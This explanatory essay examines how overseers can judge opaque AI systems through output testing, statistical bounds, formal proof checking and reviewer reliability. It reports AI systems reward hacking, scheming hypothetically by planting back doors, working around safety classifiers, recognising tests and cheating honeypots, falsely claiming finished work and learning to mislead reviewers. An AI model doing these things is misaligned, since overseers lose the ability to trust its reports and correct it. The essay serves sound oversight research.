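# Overseeing opaque AI by its outputs, by staged review and by interpretability

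## What can an overseer examine when an AI system is opaque?

Most AI systems in the news are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic procedure. Engineers choose the general form of the function and supply the data. The people responsible for such a system (its developers, an outside auditor, a company that buys it, a regulator) can hold a complete copy of it and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. A system is opaque when they can't explain this. Its overseers must decide whether to trust its work, and when to stop it, without the explanation that a programmer can usually give for a payroll program.

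### How developers train a network

A network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. Nearly all of the network's parameters are weights.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard way of setting them. Researchers collect examples that pair an input $x$ with a correct label $y$, such as a picture of an animal and the animal's name. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction $f_w(x)$ lies from $y$, and one common choice is the squared difference $(y - f_w(x))^2$. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights $w$ over and over so that the average loss on the examples falls. Most such algorithms use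 gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a toy network has a single weight, $w$, and multiplies its input by it. The only training example pairs the input 2 with the label 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared loss is 16. The derivative of the loss is $-2 \cdot 2 \cdot (6-2) = -16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight rises by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ close to 3. Nobody typed in the 3, but anyone who reads it can tell that the network triples its input.

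Language models go through the same kind of adjustment on a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, they refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In both stages, no one writes down the rules that the finished model will follow.

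### Why holding every parameter is not enough

A person who has a large model's weights can reproduce any of its outputs by arithmetic, but lacks a description short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the model will do on an untried input. Reading the weights one at a time does not provide that description. One number in the toy network stood for "triple the input", but a language model is unlikely to have a single number that stands for "refuse to write malware". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same assessment, deep learning models represent information in a highly distributed way across many neurons, and developers have only a minimal ability to explain why a model made one decision over another.

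The training record does not resolve this opacity either. Stein and Raidl point out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learned, because small differences in the starting weights can lead to quite different results, each update affects later ones, and the whole process depends on the training data. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since removing these features would change how such systems learn. Their argument concerns how the weights were produced and leaves open how far researchers can explain a finished network by studying it directly.

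Secrecy and lack of technical training can also make a system opaque. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owners keep it proprietary, though its documentation suggests it is not especially complex. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but it does much less for a large neural network, because the computation is so complex that the developers find it as hard to understand as anyone else does.

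Doboszewski and Elder, two philosophers who study the use of machine learning in astronomy, argue that a system can be reliable even if no one can explain its inner workings. Scientists relied on microscopes because the instruments performed well within a wider body of knowledge, and they can trust an algorithm in the same way if it consistently gives the right output under some known range of conditions. But Doboszewski and Elder add that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. For AI systems, most of the difficulty is in finding such checks.

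### Output, visible work and internal computation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a riddle to show the difference between a model that answers straight away and a reasoning model, which first writes out a chain of thought. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The first model answers "sugar cube". The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its chain of thought, then answers "coffee bean".

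An overseer of the reasoning model could examine its output, its visible intermediate work and its internal computation. The output is the answer, which the overseer can compare with the right one. The visible intermediate work is the text about pencils and candles. If the model operates as an agent with tools such as a web browser, this work also includes plans, drafts and the commands it ran. The internal computation consists of the model's weights and its activations (the numbers its neurons produced while it processed the riddle).

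Outputs are the easiest of these to collect, but each shows only how the system responded to one input. The visible work is in plain language and may expose a bad argument behind a correct answer. However, the same opaque network wrote it, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the answer. The internal computation did determine the answer, but people cannot read it directly, so interpretability researchers develop ways to make sense of it.

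Someone else often controls what an overseer can examine. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as only the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the inner workings, including weights and activations. A hospital that sends questions to a vendor's model over the internet has black-box access, and it sees the chain of thought only if the vendor displays it. A university laboratory that downloads a model's weights has white-box access. Authors define these categories slightly differently. Casper and colleagues put documentation, code and training data into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access.

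Philosophers also call an opaque system "a black box", which can be confused with black-box access, a limit on what an overseer may examine. Opacity limits what the overseer can explain after examining the system, so a university laboratory with every weight on its own disks still faces an opaque system.

### Judging the work and judging its producer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two ways to evaluate whether an output has a certain property. Evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the output, and process-focused to the extent that it examines whatever produced the output. Suppose a reader wants to know whether some professors' textbook on string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, is accurate and up to date. Output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to understand its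 claims. Process-focused evaluation means looking into the professors' reputation and the peer review. A reader who cannot follow the physics has to rely almost entirely on the reputation and the peer review.

Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, Bob gives a detective a detailed account of what he was doing on the night of a murder. She believes him, partly because the account is coherent and partly because she doubts that he could make up one this good. The second reason would not hold if Bob were a superintelligence, because he could then make up such an account.

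Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the dependence exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{story})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{story})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{story} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{story} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detective starts at even odds. Bob would tell a story this detailed 80% of the time if his alibi were true, and an ordinary Bob would manage it 5% of the time if it were false. The last fraction is then 80/5, or 16, and she ends up about 94% confident that the alibi is true. If Bob can instead fabricate anything, so that he tells an equally good story 80% of the time when the alibi is false, the fraction drops to 1 and the same alibi leaves her at even odds.

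Motive matters as well as what Bob can do. In Carlsmith's companion example, a manager reviews code written by an employee. The review may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes but still miss bugs that the employee hides on purpose. It is enough if the manager also has good grounds to think that the employee is not hiding anything. People often have such grounds for trusting a colleague, but Carlsmith thinks they may be harder to come by for an AI system. If so, overseers have to rely more on checking the output.

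Some output checks hardly depend on who produced the output. If someone claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can check the claim with a calculator. In the formula, a false claim of this kind has essentially no chance of passing, however capable the producer is. Carlsmith is accordingly most optimistic about handing AI the kinds of research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. Checking a research strategy or a safety argument depends more on the producer, as it did with Bob's alibi.

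### "Process-focused" does not mean "process supervision"

Carlsmith's "process-focused evaluation" is much broader than what machine learning calls process supervision, though readers who know the latter term tend to equate the two. Process supervision means feedback on the visible steps of a piece of work. For example, a grader might mark every line of a model's written proof, whereas under outcome supervision the grader would mark only the final result.

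Carlsmith includes evidence about how a system generalises, meaning how its behaviour carries over from cases people can check to cases they can't. Suppose examiners can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a system on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2, which gives them some evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3. He also includes what he calls transparency. This covers interpretability and, as he explains in the next essay of the series, readable chains of thought and Eric Drexler's "open agency", in which people assemble a system from separate opaque components so that the overall planning stays open to view.

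The physics example consists of nothing but outputs. It counts as process-focused because the examiners use those outputs to learn about the system, and then rely on what they have learned where they can no longer mark the answers. So the place where an overseer looks does not determine which kind of evaluation is going on:

| What the overseer does | Object examined | Kind of evaluation | Kind of supervision, if used as feedback |
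|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the final answer | Output | Output-focused | Outcome supervision |
| Marks each written step | Visible work | Output-focused as to the step; process-focused if the steps serve as evidence of how the system reached its answer | Process supervision |
| Tests easier problems to predict performance on harder ones | Outputs | Process-focused | Neither, since the aim is prediction |
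| Studies the activations | Internal computation | Process-focused | Neither, since nobody marks visible steps |

### Reward hacking and scheming

A system can pass a check on its outputs without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as what happens when a system trained on a reward earns a high reward in this way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which researchers wanted a robot hand to learn to grasp objects, and people judged its success on a screen that showed the scene from a single angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because people rewarded what looked like a grasp and training reinforced whatever earned the reward. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that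 made depth easier to judge.

Scheming means behaving well under observation in order to pursue a hidden aim later. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code whenever people review it, then plant a back door in the first change that nobody will read. Definitions vary. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any system that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. It contrasts this with Carlsmith's narrower 2023 definition, in which the system behaves well in training to gain power later.

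Better measurement of the output can expose the robot hand but not the coding assistant, because the code under review has nothing wrong with it. By the detective's arithmetic, a pass barely shifts the odds between a capable schemer and a trustworthy system, since both pass the review about equally often. Carlsmith therefore expects schemers that are good enough at pretending to be hard to detect from behaviour alone. The comparison with microscopes also fails here, because a microscope has no aim that a false reading would serve. An overseer who takes scheming seriously needs either checks that hold whoever did the work, as with the multiplication, or evidence that the system cannot shape by behaving well. Internal computation is the obvious place to look for such evidence, though Carlsmith allows that some AI systems might be able to manipulate their internal states too.

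## How much can testing outputs prove?

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to tidy its file servers but worries that the agent will delete files people still need. Nobody can tell whether it will by reading its weights, so the company runs an output-based evaluation, which means giving the agent some work and judging it by what it does.

The testers first turn the worry into a property they can judge from a record of the run, such as "the agent deleted a file that its instructions did not cover". Next they choose inputs, here folders of files with a request attached. They run each folder more than once, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, and the same folder can lead to a deletion in one run but not in another. A grader then marks every run. For this property, the grader can be a script that compares the folder before and after the run. Vaguer properties need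 an AI model or a person as grader, and people make mistakes too. Finally, the company sets a pass threshold, preferably before anyone has seen the results. Suppose it requires 3,000 runs without a deletion, and the agent passes.

### The bound for a clean record

The agent's failure rate could still be above zero. Let $p$ be the chance that it fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the higher $p$ is, the luckier the agent must have been. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any $p$ so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where

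$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, simplifies this by taking logarithms. That gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05$, which is about $-3$. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe this "Rule of Three" as very accurate for large $n$. The rule is also familiar in medicine, where Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate.

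| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 10 |

So the company's 3,000 clean runs are compatible with about 10,000 unwanted deletions in 10 million uses. The true number may be far lower, because 0.1% is an upper bound. The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a higher rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance of the rate being under 0.1%. If the company finds one deletion and decides to tolerate it, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the company needs about 4,700 runs in total to get back to 0.1%.

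Failures at these low rates do happen. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored in its internal use of the model. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 3,000 completions would contain no such case about 74% of the time.

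The arithmetic also assumes independent runs, and repeated runs on the same folder may not be independent. If the company builds 30 folders and runs the agent 100 times on each, it learns a great deal about those 30 folders. But if the agent fails only on certain kinds of folder, the sample size is effectively 30, and even with no failures in the test, nearly 10% of all folders could still cause one.

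### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Few evaluations can run three million tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour. One wording of a request for a poison recipe might get an answer once in 10,000 tries and another once in 1,000. A tester who tries each wording once will almost certainly see two refusals, although the second wording is ten times as likely to get an answer.

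The forecast rests on how the worst queries get worse as the set of queries grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

$$\log \tfrac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line here. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor.

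In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability, $Q$, of at least 1 in 10,000, and the single worst query has one of 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, $-\log Q$ falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, over this tenfold step in rarity. If the same factor applies to the next two tenfold steps, it falls to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. A deployment with 100,000 queries should therefore include one that gets the recipe about 2% of the time, even though no query in the test had a probability above 0.1%.

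In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a Claude model write 100,000 queries that tried to extract instructions for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

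These experiments mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but only a rough measure of whether a model would give useful instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

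Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. The chance of at least one failure over $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, it comes to more than 99%.

For a developer, this improves on counting passes because it can help them anticipate a failure before anyone has seen one. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by three orders of magnitude at most, on models from 2024, and popular systems answer billions of queries a day. They also deliberately left out any difference in kind between the test queries and the real ones. And a line through ten points depends heavily on which ten queries happened to rank highest.

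### Where real use departs from the tests

The $3/n$ bound needs the same assumption, that the tests are a random sample of real use. Even if this holds at first, a rare trigger can become more common later. Suppose the file agent deletes things only when a disk fills up during a backup, which happens once in 100,000 runs. A random sample of 3,000 runs has about a 3% chance of including such a case. The bound on the average failure rate is still correct, but it would stop being correct in a week when every disk fills up, or once an attacker learns about the trigger and starts filling disks on purpose.

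Users also find new uses for a system, often involving longer tasks. OpenAI had to pause internal deployment of a model for long-running tasks after several incidents. It then built new tests from the failures it had observed, reasoning that tests should match both the mix and the length of real tasks. It reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is probably the most direct way to make tests resemble real use, but it can only be done after incidents have happened.

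Testers can't produce some inputs at all. Carlsmith's example is a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Testers can't supply real proof of this, so they can't observe how an AI system would act on it. They could test a system on jobs that take many months, but nobody can run thousands of those before a release.

Carlsmith is most concerned about inputs that are too dangerous to test. The direct way to test whether a powerful system would seize control of its developer's computers is to give it a real opportunity, but if it does seize control, the developer may not get a second attempt. Developers therefore have to infer behaviour in dangerous situations from behaviour in safe ones, and the inference has to be right the first time. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

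He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. People are rightly confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right at the first attempt. But as systems become more capable, fewer tests are safe. A very persuasive system might be dangerous in any long conversation, and one that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most existing computers. Each jump to a new level of danger is then another first attempt.

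### When the model recognises the test

Even tests that closely copy real use can mislead, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A larger sample doesn't correct for this evaluation awareness.

The arithmetic of the bound makes this plain. Suppose the file agent never deletes anything when it recognises a test, and it mistakes a share $d$ of the tests for real use. If it fails at rate $p$ in real use and in those mistaken cases, its chance of failing a test is only $dp$. A clean record of $n$ tests then gives

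$$dp \le \frac{3}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{3}{dn}.$$

If the agent recognizes nine in ten tests as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate after 3,000 clean runs is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognizes all of them, $d$ is zero and there is no bound, however many tests the company runs. Testers usually don't know $d$, and more tests of the same kind give the agent the same clues that it is being tested.

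In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models whether each transcript came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

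Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice by itself. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A set of questions that suited one model could also lower another's score by up to 0.08. Small differences between models' scores are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the scores overall are well above chance.

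The developers' own reports show the same trend. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic said that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier models, and its card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, adds that the model does not always say when it is aware of being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to close to the American level within months.

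*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports the newest figures, which come from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded from readings of the model's internals that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of test awareness.

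*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The results seemed unreliable to the evaluator because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

### How far awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, this has little effect on their behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), however, argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Schoen works at Apollo Research,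 which tests AI systems for scheming, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that how much output tests can prove may depend on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice tested two models on a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34% without it and 7% with it.

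Fable 5.2 had also looked much better than Opus 5.5 on a wider set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time against about 30%. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. From a brief look, peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, anyone who relied on the honeypots would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was more honest, when it was only better at recognizing honeypots.

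Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from logs of real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being in a test appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

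Hsu and Arnesen thought the models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was the opposite, a test of whether they would resist maliciously planted instructions, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a model always behaves better under test, and an unadjusted test score could be too high or too low.

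The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and OpenAI has tried building them from real conversations with the personal details removed. Infobae reports that the company warned that models can detect even these tests if the simulated tool replies contain inconsistencies. Newer models may also detect a test that earlier ones did not, so testers have to keep making the setting more realistic.

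### If something else rules out scheming

Carlsmith argues that behavioural tests are still useful for powerful systems. He points out that people judge one another almost entirely by behaviour, without reliable lie detectors or much understanding of the brain, and that experiments on people are slow, expensive and tightly restricted. Researchers can put an AI system through a huge range of safe situations at computer speed. When they find something worrying, such as blackmail, they can vary the situation one detail at a time until they know what triggers it. They can also retrain the system in different ways and see how its behaviour changes overall.

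Carlsmith hopes this will grow into a science of AI psychology, with theories good enough to predict behaviour in untested situations. There is too much work for human researchers alone, so he expects AI systems to do much of it. He finds it plausible that developers will soon test AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone tests people in the most trusted jobs.

Carlsmith's condition is that the system isn't scheming, since a capable schemer could steer researchers towards the wrong theory. He regards ruling out scheming as the hardest part of the whole problem. Once other evidence has ruled it out, researchers still can't be sure how the system will behave when it moves from safe to dangerous situations, but nothing is working to hide the difficulties, and they can study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another.

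The argument seems right as far as it goes, and it changes the purpose of a large test programme. The $3/n$ bound treats each test as another random draw from the same set of cases, whereas Carlsmith wants tests that explain why a system fails, because an explanation can apply to cases outside the sample. However, ruling out scheming wouldn't remove evaluation awareness. A wrong guess about what the test was measuring was enough to make the models in the OpenAI study do badly, even without a hidden aim. Ordinary investigation can at least uncover that kind of error, and Hsu and Arnesen found it by comparing the tests with records of real use.

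## What if the reviewer cannot tell a good output from a bad one?

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it notices only a share $s$ of them, a system that fails at rate $p$ appears to fail at rate $sp$, and $n$ clean tests show only that $p \le 3/(sn)$. A script that compares a folder before and after a run has an $s$ close to 1. A person who checks a long research paper may notice one serious error in ten, so 3,000 papers with no visible error would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. The reviewer usually has no idea what $s$ is.

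The size of $s$ depends mostly on the task. A computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Running tests on a program is nearly as mechanical, but somebody has to choose the tests. Much research needs an expert to judge it, and on some questions experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however long it is.

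On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a version in the proof checker Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. Lean would reject a proof with an error like that, because the next step wouldn't follow. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)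 credits outside experts.

Human readers have to check the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. In August, OpenAI had released a much smaller set, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for all ten results.

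Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but mistakenly writes a statement about even numbers that are both above 2 and below 2. There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true and Lean accepts a very short proof of it.

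Real mismatches are harder to spot. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and supplied a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The flaw is therefore probably not fatal, but mathematicians had spent a month studying the written proof, relying on Lean code for a different one.

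Even with this weakness, formal proof greatly reduces the reviewer's work, from following the whole argument to reading the theorem and its definitions. It doesn't show whether the result is new or important.

### Programs that must pass tests

A computer can run tests on a program as mechanically as it checks a proof, but each test covers only certain inputs, and a person decided what the program should do with them.

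SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of how well AI models program, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the existing code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix without access to the tests. It succeeds if the tests for the problem now pass and the tests for the rest of the code still pass. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three software engineers independently reviewed each one to screen out unfair tests.

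In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable model or person:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. A correct fix that called the function something else, or did without it, failed at once.
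- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had not asked for. One description set out a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that followed the problem descriptions exactly might therefore score no more than about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

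Models could also pass the faulty tests if they had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

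Repeating the tests would not have exposed these faults, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result every time. Three reviewers per problem had also missed them, and people found them only by looking closely at cases where a strong model and the tests disagreed. Because the audit started from failures, it provides little evidence of how often the tests accept wrong code. Accepting wrong code is the more dangerous error for an overseer, and finding it would require an audit of the passes.

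### Work that only experts can judge

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The company had trouble judging them itself. It first claimed six solutions and then took one back, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In October the company announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of modern physics. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct.

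Mathematicians agree on what a correct proof is, but reviewers of machine-learning research agree much less on whether a question matters and whether an experiment answers it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

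Carlsmith ranks what he calls conceptual research as the hardest kind to evaluate. Physics and biology also have fuzzy questions, but experiments keep correcting the answers, and mathematics has formal methods. In philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it", and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Some AI safety questions are also conceptual, such as how far findings about today's models apply to much more capable ones.

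### Training a model on a weak reviewer's approval

A reviewer who misses errors causes more trouble when developers also use the reviews to train the system. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured this effect using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of. The models were trained on two tasks with known answers, questions about long reading passages and programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

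After the training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs.

What this means for an overseer depends on how many outputs are correct to begin with. Let $c$ be the share of correct outputs, $a$ the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct one, and $b$ the false positive rate. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is then

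$$\frac{(1-c)\,b}{(1-c)\,b + c\,a}$$

Suppose half the outputs are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and a share $b$ = 20% of the wrong ones. About 18% of the accepted outputs are then wrong. If training raises $b$ by 24 points, to 44%, about 33% of the accepted outputs are wrong, even though the model is no worse at the task.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so people tended to mark its answers "unsure". The better reward removed much of the pressure to mislead, but reviewers had little way of recognising that the answers were right.

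The exact percentages probably don't apply to current systems, because the experiment used small models and hurried reviewers, but later models still produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports from 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures are poor evidence of how many errors get past reviewers on ordinary work, because they cover only cases that somebody caught, on tasks chosen so that any claim of success had to be false.

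### Errors that nobody intends

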